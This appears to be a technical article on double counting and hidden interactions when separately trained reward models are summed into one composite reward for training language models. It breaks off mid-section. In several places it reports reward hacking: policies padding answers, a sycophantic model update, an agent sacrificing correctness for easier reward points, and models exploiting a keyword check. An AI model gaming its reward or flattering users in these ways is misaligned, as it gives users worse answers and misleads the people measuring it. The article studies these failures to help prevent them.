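# Double counting and hidden interactions when separately trained reward models are combined

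## What a composite reward is and why it is used

A composite reward is a single score that combines several separate scores, called component rewards, and that a training process tries to maximize. Developers use composite rewards in reinforcement learning, where a language model or robot produces outputs, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that scored well. One component might come from a model trained to recognize helpful answers, another from a model trained to recognize harmful ones, and a third from a few lines of code that count words. Components often respond to some of the same properties of an output, and sometimes one rewards what another penalizes, so training on their sum can produce behavior that is hard to predict from the individual components.

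### How preferences become a score

Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs. The training data usually consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on this kind of training, gives a typical pair. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, the preferred answer gives Rayleigh scattering as the cause, and the rejected answer is vague about light and the atmosphere.

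Such a mark gives an order and no number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, supplies the numbers. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use by writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r:

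P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer, called a head, that produces a single score. They run both answers of a pair through the network and adjust it to reduce the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts,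 which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the scores summarize noisy judgements.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt. Adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt and subtracting 2 from every answer to another leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write the shifted reward as r(x, y) + C(x), where C can be any function of the prompt. No amount of preference data can determine C. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but one overall shift still leaves the offset of each prompt undetermined. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore means nothing by itself and can't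 be compared with a 3 on another.

The gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is the log odds that a judge prefers one to the other. It measures how reliably judges agree rather than how much the difference matters, so a trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that judges dispute.

### Training a policy on the score

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. They want outputs with high scores, but they also want the policy to stay close to the model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective, which is to choose the policy π that maximizes

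E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. In the second, π_ref is the starting model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. This KL penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are accurate, and it preserves some variety in the outputs. Without enough of it, training leads to overoptimization, where the reward still rises while real quality falls. Lambert mentions verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic.

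The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_opt back into the objective shows why it is the best policy. For any policy π, the objective on a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt ). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π_opt. In practice, Z(x) takes too much computation because it is a sum over every possible answer, and reinforcement learning algorithms only approach the solution by sampling.

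The formula, known as an exponential tilt, multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. When β is 1, an answer that scores 2 points above another has its probability relative to the other multiplied by e², about 7.4. Halving β raises that factor to about 55. Adding the arbitrary offset C(x) to the score has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same amount. More generally, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, which Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma.

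### Adding scores together

The most common way to combine component rewards r₁, …, r_n is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = Σ w_k r_k(x, y)

Each w_k is a nominal weight, the number by which the designer multiplies component k. The offsets remain harmless in a weighted sum because each depends only on the prompt, so their weighted sum does too. Wang and colleagues point out that the offsets are no longer harmless once a designer applies a nonlinear function to the scores before adding them.

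Substituting R into the exponential tilt turns the sum into a product. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(w₁r₁/β), then by exp(w₂r₂/β), and so on for each component. Two identical components, each with a weight of 1, therefore give the same policy as one component with a weight of 2, because the formula does not correct for duplication.

A sum also lets a good score on one quality offset a bad score on another. Wang and colleagues give an example with two qualities and a reference answer for each. One response beats each reference 90% of the time. Another beats the reference for quality A only 45% of the time but the reference for quality B 99% of the time. When these rates are converted to Bradley-Terry scores and added, the two totals are equal, so training does not favor the response that is good in both respects.

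Components come in three kinds. Some are separately trained reward models. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each from its own copy of a 220-million-parameter network. Others are heads of a multi-head reward model such as ArmoRM, a single network with several outputs that each score a different quality. The rest are written rules, which need no training.

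A composite reward often mixes these kinds. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using models to decline unsafe requests, adds together a score of 0 to 3 from a judge model that compares whole attempts at a task, a score of 0 to 2 from a rule that checks formatting, and a penalty for length. The penalty is zero up to 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and then grows linearly, so a turn of 800 tokens loses one point. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) uses a weighted sum of seven terms, such as correctness, format and the amount of reasoning.

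One reason designers split a reward into parts is to measure outputs more finely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward treats all wrong outputs alike, while a composite reward gives partial credit, with one term for using the right elements and another for arranging them correctly. Splitting also lets developers change one part without changing the others. For example, a developer who wants shorter answers can rewrite the length rule and keep the same helpfulness model.

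Different qualities may also need different data. The InstructGPT team had a single reward model and had to tell labelers how to handle conflicts between criteria, such as when a user asked for something harmful. The team put helpfulness first in the training data, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what it really cared about. With separate models, labelers can judge each quality on prompts that suit it, and the designer can set the priorities afterwards through the weights, provided the weights have the effect they appear to have.

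### From scores to updates

Training algorithms usually use an advantage, which is how much better an output scored than some baseline, rather than the raw score. A positive advantage makes the output more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Older methods train a second large network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers to a math problem, and the composite reward gives one point for a correct result and one for correct formatting. One answer earns both points, one is right but badly formatted, one is wrong but well formatted, and one earns nothing. The totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 1 and a standard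 deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which would make the outer values ±1.22.) Training therefore treats the two middle answers identically, although only one of them solved the problem.

According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), existing work that uses several rewards generally adds them up and then applies GRPO to the total.

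### Where the sum goes wrong

In a hypothetical example, a developer combines a helpfulness model, a correctness model and a brevity rule, each with a weight of 1. Both models have learned to reward long answers, because the answers that judges preferred tended to be longer. Each model adds 0.5 points for every extra 100 words, whatever the words contain, and the brevity rule subtracts 0.6. Together the models add 1 point per 100 words, so the combined reward rises by 0.4, even though the developer expected shorter answers because the penalty is larger than either model's bonus alone. With β at 1, the optimal policy makes an answer with 300 words of padding about 3.3 times as likely, relative to the unpadded version, as it was before training. If only one model rewarded length, that relative likelihood would instead fall to 0.74 times its earlier value.

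Double counting means giving credit more than once for the same property because several components measure it. Some of the credit may be deserved, since a longer answer, for example, can contain more information. But errors that the components share add up in the same way, and a second model's agreement with the first may only reflect the same error.

A component can also have more or less influence on training than its assigned weight implies, even when it doesn't overlap with the others. This actual influence, or effective weight, depends on how widely the component's scores vary and on how the algorithm rescales them. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into programs, notes that when rewards are normalized after they are summed, components with high variance can dominate whatever weights the designer chose. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much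 easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

Giving a quality more weight in a composite reward does not guarantee more of that quality. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a baseline reward with three weighted variants, each meant to favor some aspect of quality. For a Llama model, the baseline gave the best results on every aspect, including those the variants were meant to favor. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model partly responded to the weights, but always with side effects on other aspects.

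Components can also interact during training in ways that their scores on a fixed set of outputs would not reveal. Interference occurs when training on the composite improves some components but makes another worse. In the invented example, a heavier brevity rule might lead the policy to cut the working it needs to reach correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a tool-using agent whose reward summed five terms, one for correctness and four for good conduct, such as grounding answers in evidence and avoiding redundant steps. The sum produced better behavior than correctness alone, but it also let the agent sacrifice correctness for conduct points, which were often easier to earn.

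Whether an added reward component helps can depend on how it is measured. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Yao and colleagues that added a reward for using visual evidence. When a keyword check scored it, the extra reward made models exploit the scoring more. The corresponding change helped in a setting where a vision-language model was the judge.

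## Why separately trained reward models overlap

Two component rewards overlap when they tend to give high scores to the same outputs. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, which ranges from −1 for a perfect inverse linear relation, through 0 for no linear relation, to 1 for a perfect direct one. Some of the overlap is legitimate. A correct answer is usually more helpful than a wrong one, so accurate reward models for helpfulness and correctness should correlate. The rest arises because developers start from the same few language models, reuse the same preference data, and rely on raters and rubrics that don't separate the qualities being scored.

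### How strongly rated qualities correlate

In some datasets raters score each answer on several qualities, so the overlap is visible before anyone trains a reward model. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced one such dataset, with five attributes rated from 0 to 4. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 annotators and collected at least three sets of ratings per answer. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, had a fine-tuned Llama 2 model answer 400 prompts once each, then scored the answers on the same attributes with ArmoRM, the multi-head reward model. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

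| Attribute | HelpSteer (human ratings) | HelpSteer2 (human ratings) | ArmoRM scores (Tsoi and Dönmez) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.16 |

Correctness and helpfulness are close to being a single measurement, since their correlation of 0.94 means that either one accounts for about 89% of the variance in the other. Coherence varies little in HelpSteer2, where almost every answer is coherent and the average is 3.64 out of 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues give this as the likely reason its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. ArmoRM's scores for coherence and helpfulness correlate far more strongly than either set of human ratings. The network may not separate the two qualities well, but Tsoi and Dönmez also used different answers, with only one per prompt,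 so both scores rise on easy prompts and fall on hard ones.

UltraFeedback, the other widely used dataset of this kind, has ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. Its attributes are helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a language model from the Swiss AI Initiative, examines a version with about 61,000 prompts, answers from 30 models, and ratings from a large Qwen model. The correlation between each pair of attributes was between 0.75 and 0.85. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.75 after the team removed the effects of prompt difficulty and of the model that wrote the answer.

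The Apertus team concluded that it could safely score answers on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge picks the better answer, each of the four attributes used alone gave almost the same accuracy, between 75.8% and 76.1%. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can look past style to substance, truthfulness reached 80.4% and helpfulness only 67.9%. Scores with a correlation of 0.64 can still differ a good deal, and here the difference included much of the judge's ability to look past style.

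### Rubrics and rules that ask for the same thing

Some of this correlation comes from the scoring instructions. The Apertus rubric for helpfulness gives the lowest score to severely incorrect answers, however comprehensive they are, and the rubric for truthfulness gives it to answers full of fabrication. The honesty rubric also covers correctness and how well the answer's confidence matches it. One factual error can therefore lower an answer's score on all three rubrics. *UltraFeedback* (2023) has similar wording in its principles for the assistant, which include giving accurate information under helpfulness and being faithful to facts under truthfulness.

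Written rules can overlap as a matter of logic. *CorrGRPO* (2026) studies a coding task with one reward for programs that run and another for programs that pass all their tests. A program that passes must also run. If a share q of the programs run and a share p pass, their correlation works out as

ρ = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

Suppose 80% of programs run. If 36% pass, the correlation between running and passing is 0.38, and if 54% pass, it is 0.54. In the CorrGRPO experiment, the pass rate rose from about 0.36 to 0.54 while the share of programs that ran stayed level, and the measured correlation also rose. The rules overlapped more as the model improved, even though the rules themselves stayed the same.

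### Raters' overall impressions

Raters also add overlap through the halo effect, in which a general impression of something affects judgements of its separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. Each HelpSteer2 annotator scored all five attributes of an answer, so someone who liked an answer for its clarity might also have given it a higher score for correctness.

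A high correlation doesn't prove that this happened, since good answers tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separates the two explanations in essay scoring by fitting a statistical model to the ratings and correlating only what the model leaves unexplained. The raw correlations between an LLM judge's trait scores ran from 0.48 to 0.79, but the average leftover correlation was 0.26. On two sets of essays where people and LLMs scored the same traits, the LLM judges kept the traits apart somewhat better than people did. The median LLM judge had a leftover correlation of 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second set, the median LLM judge had 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

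Raters can also appear to measure a quality that they have not assessed separately. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of grading second-language writing, asked GPT-4.1 for a single overall grade for each text. These grades had a rank correlation of 0.927 with the reference scores for linguistic complexity. A reward model for complexity could therefore pass a validation test while measuring little besides general quality.

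### Shared preference data and base models

Two reward models trained on the same pairs can learn from nearly the same labels even when each is meant to capture a different attribute. The Apertus team built about 246,000 pairs by scoring up to 24 answers per prompt on four attributes and pairing the answers with the highest and lowest averages. The median average was 4.998 out of 5 for chosen answers and 1.003 for rejected ones, where 1 is the minimum. Averages this close to the ends of the scale are possible only if all four scores are also close to the ends, so in a typical pair every attribute favors the same answer. A developer who trained a helpfulness model and a truthfulness model on these pairs would get two models that both measure general quality.

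The source of the labels may also matter. *RoPoLL* (2026) measures the correlation between 13 LLM judges when they score the same attributes. The average was 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have human labels, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. RoPoLL argues that judges trained on rubrics like GPT-4's converge on similar scores, but the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate that cause. Under RoPoLL's model, a panel whose members correlate at γ never carries more information than 1/γ independent judges, or about two judges on HelpSteer2 and 1.4 on UltraFeedback.

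Developers who collect fresh data may still start from the same pretrained network. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They recorded how each model scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. In earlier work they describe, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how differently the models ranked words.

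To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on each base model with identical data and settings. The difference reappeared and persisted as they added preference data. They also found it in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any reward training. Reward models don't usually score single words, and the size of the effect may differ for full answers. Still, two component rewards built on Llama probably share leanings that didn't come from either one's preference data.

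### Surface biases across models from different makers

Length, formatting and a confident tone are easy for a network to detect, and in preference data they often accompany better answers. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested how much of a reward model's behavior such features could reproduce. They built a reward from simple measurements, trained a language model on it, and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model for the reference score. Rewarding word count alone raised the reference score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps, then lowered it. When they multiplied word count by a penalty for repetition and a measure of relevance to the question, the rank correlation between their reward and the reference score reached 0.86. Two reward models that respond to these features will overlap even if their developers shared no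 data.

Two reward models may not share a particular bias, or may have it in opposite directions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, including three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from OpenAssistant. To test for length bias, it compared how often each model scored a correct answer to a math question above a wrong one when the correct answer was concise and when it was padded. The OpenAssistant model favored the padded version. Several newer models, whose makers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding the scores of an older model and a newer one might therefore cancel some of the length bias, while adding the scores of two of the newer ones could double the penalty on long answers.

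Other biases had the same direction in all five models. Every model scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were prefaced with an admission of doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer had such a preface. Fein and colleagues also tested agreement with the user, keeping only questions that a model scored correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. A composite reward that combined two or more of these models would reward confidence and agreement with the user more than once.

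All five also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Three of the five models share Skywork's training process, so the audit covers fewer independent developers than models.

The evidence on social biases is more mixed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, evaluated 27 reward models and examined five closely. Leading models tended to score sentences that went against racial and religious stereotypes above sentences that repeated them, but did the reverse for gender and occupation. When a separate test changed only the pronouns, the direction of the gender bias varied from model to model. The models more clearly shared a weakness in safety, where discrimination was the category in which four of the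 five most often failed to score the safe answer higher. Choosing models by benchmark score would not reliably avoid gender stereotypes. Across 24 models, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes.

### How a multi-head model is built

The heads of a multi-head reward model share a base model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model already trained on pairwise preferences. They froze the network and attached a new output layer with 19 heads. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and each head computes its own weighted sum of them.

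The heads were fitted to ratings from eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Five heads predict the HelpSteer attributes, five predict UltraFeedback scores, five concern code, one concerns safety, and three predict overall scores from other datasets. Few answers had ratings for every objective, so the training loss covered only the ratings available.

Several of the 19 objectives are near-duplicates. Helpfulness appears twice, and HelpSteer's correctness is much like UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues noticed this but kept the objectives separate because people rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, using different rubrics. Keeping them separate preserves any difference between the human and GPT-4 ratings, but it also leaves what they share in the model twice.

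A second small network, the gating network, then combines the heads. It takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It can give more weight to safety for a prompt that might provoke an unsafe answer, and more to helpfulness for a math problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gating network on ten datasets of paired answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss and keeping everything else frozen. The designer of such a model never chooses nominal weights, because the network computes the weights for each prompt.

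Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative have no way to cancel that. So before combining the heads, the model adjusts each one:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

The team chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity head over UltraFeedback. With Pearson's correlation, λᵢ would equal the covariance of the unadjusted score and the verbosity score, divided by the variance of the verbosity score.

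The correction removes the overlap due to verbosity but leaves other sources of overlap. If two helpfulness heads correlate at 0.9 with each other and each correlates at 0.5 with verbosity, the correction lowers their correlation with each other only to (0.9 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. The heads no longer reward verbosity on this dataset, but they still largely duplicate each other. Their correlation with verbosity is also zero only for answers like those in UltraFeedback, and a policy in training may write quite different ones.

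ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on Llama 3 8B. The test doesn't measure how ArmoRM behaves when a policy trains against it.

### Whether shared heads overlap more than separate models

Reward heads that share a network may or may not overlap. If the features are f and head k computes aₖ · f, the covariance between heads j and k is aⱼᵀ F aₖ, where F is the covariance matrix of the features. Heads overlap heavily when they put weight on the same high-variance features, and not at all when their covariance is zero. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyzes a model of this form, with one head for overall preference and others for attributes. It assumes that the overall score and the combined attribute scores correlate positively, because better answers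 tend to be better on several attributes.

Heads on a shared network probably overlap more than separately trained networks, because an error in the shared features can reach every head, while separate networks may make different errors. In ArmoRM, the heads can only use features that remained after earlier training on a single overall preference. The published correlations are consistent with this. ArmoRM's scores for *different* UltraFeedback attributes correlated with helpfulness at 0.81 to 0.88, while RoPoLL's judges correlated at 0.71 on average when scoring the *same* attributes. Scores seem to depend at least as much on which model gives them as on which attribute they are meant to measure.

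However, that comparison mixes different outputs and different kinds of scorer. Separate networks also have much in common when they share a base model and training data, and ArmoRM's near-zero correlation between complexity and helpfulness shows that a shared network can still distinguish some qualities. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would train the same attributes separately and in a shared network, on the same data, and compare the correlations on the same outputs.

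### Separating length from quality during training

Developers can also train heads not to overlap. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of their scores has to predict which answer people preferred. An added penalty pushes the quality head's correlation with answer length toward 0 and the length head's toward 1. Another penalty pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward being perpendicular. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both penalties, so the method also fixes the size of the weights. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone.

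On a test set from OpenAssistant, Kendall's rank correlation between reward and answer length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of the pairs. When GPT-4 judged policies against the original model, those trained with the new reward model also did better than policies of similar answer length trained with an ordinary one.

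ODIN still favors longer answers. When the preferred answer was longer, ODIN chose it 82.4% of the time, down from 86.8%. When the preferred answer was shorter, ODIN chose it only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% but still below chance. Some of this imbalance may reflect real quality that comes with length. It may also reflect how Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured correlation, using batches that mix answers to many prompts. The method also requires developers to name and measure the nuisance feature, which is easy for length but would be much harder for flattery.

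### Measuring overlap in the outputs that training uses

A Bradley-Terry model gives each prompt an arbitrary offset. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so the offset has no effect on it. A correlation pooled over many prompts includes these offsets, so it is partly arbitrary when both models are Bradley-Terry models. In heads fitted to ratings, the offsets mostly reflect how hard the prompt was, but training doesn't use those either.

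Suppose two components, A and B, score four answers to an easy prompt and four to a hard one. Each cell gives A's score, then B's.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7, 7 | 7, 9 | 9, 7 | 9, 9 |
| Hard | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Within each prompt, A's score doesn't help predict B's, so the correlation is 0. Pooled over all eight answers, it is 0.9. The average scores for the two prompts are 8 and 2, which contributes 9 to both the variance and the covariance, while the differences within a prompt add only 1 to the variance. If answers 1 and 4 are removed from each row, A and B always disagree about which of a prompt's two remaining answers is better, yet the pooled correlation is still 0.8. A developer looking at that number might discard B as redundant.

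The solution is to subtract from each score the average for its prompt, and then correlate what remains:

r̃ₖ(x, y) = rₖ(x, y) − average of rₖ over the answers to x

The Apertus team did this and also subtracted an average for each answering model, because strong models in its pool of 30 did well on every attribute. The correlations fell by about 0.1, so that dataset had some inflation, but much less than the invented example. Fein and colleagues point out that length-bias corrections that rely on a pooled statistic may not help when a system must choose among answers to one prompt.

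Another way to compare attributes within a prompt is to count how often they favor different answers. In HelpSteer's human ratings, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness did so in only 2.7% of the pairs where neither was tied. The figure was 16% to 19% for UltraFeedback's attributes and 23% for HelpSteer's verbosity. Unrelated attributes would disagree about half the time. Verbosity and helpfulness therefore usually agreed in the human ratings, even though ArmoRM's pooled scores for them were negatively correlated on the model's own outputs.

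Overlap can change with the model that writes the answers, which is one reason to measure it on answers from the policy in training instead of on a public dataset. The correlations between HelpSteer attributes shifted when stronger models supplied the answers, and the overlap between running and passing in CorrGRPO grew over a single training run. Tsoi and Dönmez found that some of their trained models wrote long, repetitive answers of up to about 970 words. When they generated the answers again with controls on repetition, the scores for both objectives in the UltraFeedback pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Repetition, which was much less common in the starting model, had been lowering both scores together, although the new answers also differed in wording and content.

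Developers therefore need to repeat the measurements as the policy changes. This takes little extra compute with GRPO, which already samples several answers to each prompt and scores them with every component. A developer can subtract each group's average, collect the results over many prompts, and recompute the correlation matrix Σ every few hundred steps. The matrix describes typical answers, so it can miss agreement between two components that occurs only on rare answers with very high scores. Developers also need a reference score or human ratings to determine whether components agree because they reward the same merit or because they share the same error.

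### EPIC distance

Subtracting an average per prompt has a more general counterpart for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures how far apart two rewards are while ignoring differences that cannot affect optimal behavior. One such difference is scale, since doubling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Φ assigns a number to every state, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. For example, a robot might earn points for approaching a door and lose them for backing away. Over a whole task, these terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the robot started.

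EPIC removes shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. If shaping raises the reward R for leaving some state, it raises the average that the formula subtracts by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

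In a one-step task, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, γ can be set to 0. The formula then reduces to the reward minus its average for that prompt, which is the same correction as before.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other. The limit is loose if the chosen transitions rarely include those that the optimal policies visit. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of this type can guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the random draws produce transitions unlike any in a learned reward's training data, so its scores for them are inaccurate. For a language model, drawing prompts and answers independently would mean scoring a recipe as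 the answer to a math problem. Sampling the answers from the policy avoids this.

Gleave and colleagues also suggested using the distance to group reward models when no true reward is available. They reasoned that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at a similar result. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. Ten reward models built on Llama could form a large group because of what they inherited from Llama.

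## What overlap does to the chosen weights

When two component rewards correlate, training that raises one tends to raise the other, so the weight on each also pushes up the other. A developer who weights helpfulness, correctness and brevity equally may therefore get a policy that improves much more on the first two than on brevity. The size of this effect depends on the weights and the correlation matrix Σ. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the developer meant the weights to express.

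### How correlated components share their weights

Suppose a developer standardizes n component rewards a₁, …, a_n, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the answers to a prompt. This sets aside differences in spread, which also change a component's influence. The composite reward is S = w₁a₁ + … + w_n a_n. Its covariance with component k, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together, is

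Cov(S, a_k) = w_k + Σ_{j≠k} w_j ρ_jk = (Σw)_k

Here ρ_jk is the correlation between components j and k, and in the last expression Σ is the correlation matrix and w the list of weights. The first term is the component's own weight. The rest is what it gains from the other components' weights, in proportion to its correlation with each. Multiplying every covariance by the component's weight and adding the results gives the variance of the composite:

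Var(S) = wᵀΣw

Take three components with a weight of 1 each. The first two correlate at 0.8, and the third is independent of both.

| Component | Nominal weight | Covariance with the sum | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.8 | 39% |
| Second | 1 | 1.8 | 39% |
| Third | 1 | 1.0 | 22% |

The correlated pair carries 3.6 of the total variance of 4.6, or 78%. Without the overlap it would carry 67%.

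In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) trace the measure used for the shares in the last column to 1968 work by Stanley and Wang, who called it the effective weight. Paruolo and colleagues object that it can be negative, so it doesn't always divide the variance into proper portions. For example, if two components have weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of −0.6, the second has a covariance of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 with the sum. A higher total then tends to go with a lower score on that component, despite its positive weight.

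The covariances also predict how fast each component rises at the start of training. Under the exponential tilt, exp(S/β), the derivative of the average of a_k with respect to 1/β equals Cov(S, a_k), measured on the policy's current outputs. In the example, the first two components initially rise 1.8 times as fast as the third. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the covariances stay the same as the policy moves, and component k gains (Σw)_k / β in total. Real scores are not normal, so the prediction becomes less reliable the further the policy moves from where it started.

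### The same effect in decorrelated components

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, describe the effect in another way. They replace the components with z = Σ^(−1/2)a, a set of scores that have no correlation with one another. Many such sets exist, and this one stays as close as possible to the original components. Since a = Σ^(1/2)z, the composite can be rewritten as

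wᵀa = (Σ^(1/2)w)ᵀz

A weighted sum therefore applies the weights Σ^(1/2)w, rather than w, to the decorrelated components. In the example, the weights 1, 1 and 1 become 1.34, 1.34 and 1 (1.34 is the square root of 1.8).

Olaleye and colleagues measure the distortion as the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 7.5° in the example. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software functions, the angle was 9.6° with two rewards, 16.0° with three and 20.7° with four. The terms of wᵀΣw that come from correlations between rewards made up 34%, 49% and 57% of the variance, respectively.

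Most of this overlap was deliberate. The rewards for format, length and structure were zero whenever the accuracy reward was zero, so they tended to rise and fall together. The correlations also pooled answers to different prompts, so they can partly reflect differences in prompt difficulty. The figures show that the distortion can be large, but not how large it is for separately trained reward models.

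### A small flaw that every component shares

Overlap can do harm even when the correlations between components look negligible. Suppose each of n components is the sum of a sound part with variance 1, independent of the other sound parts, and 0.3 times a shared flaw, also with variance 1, such as a bias toward confident language. The correlation between any two components is then only 0.09 / 1.09, or about 0.08.

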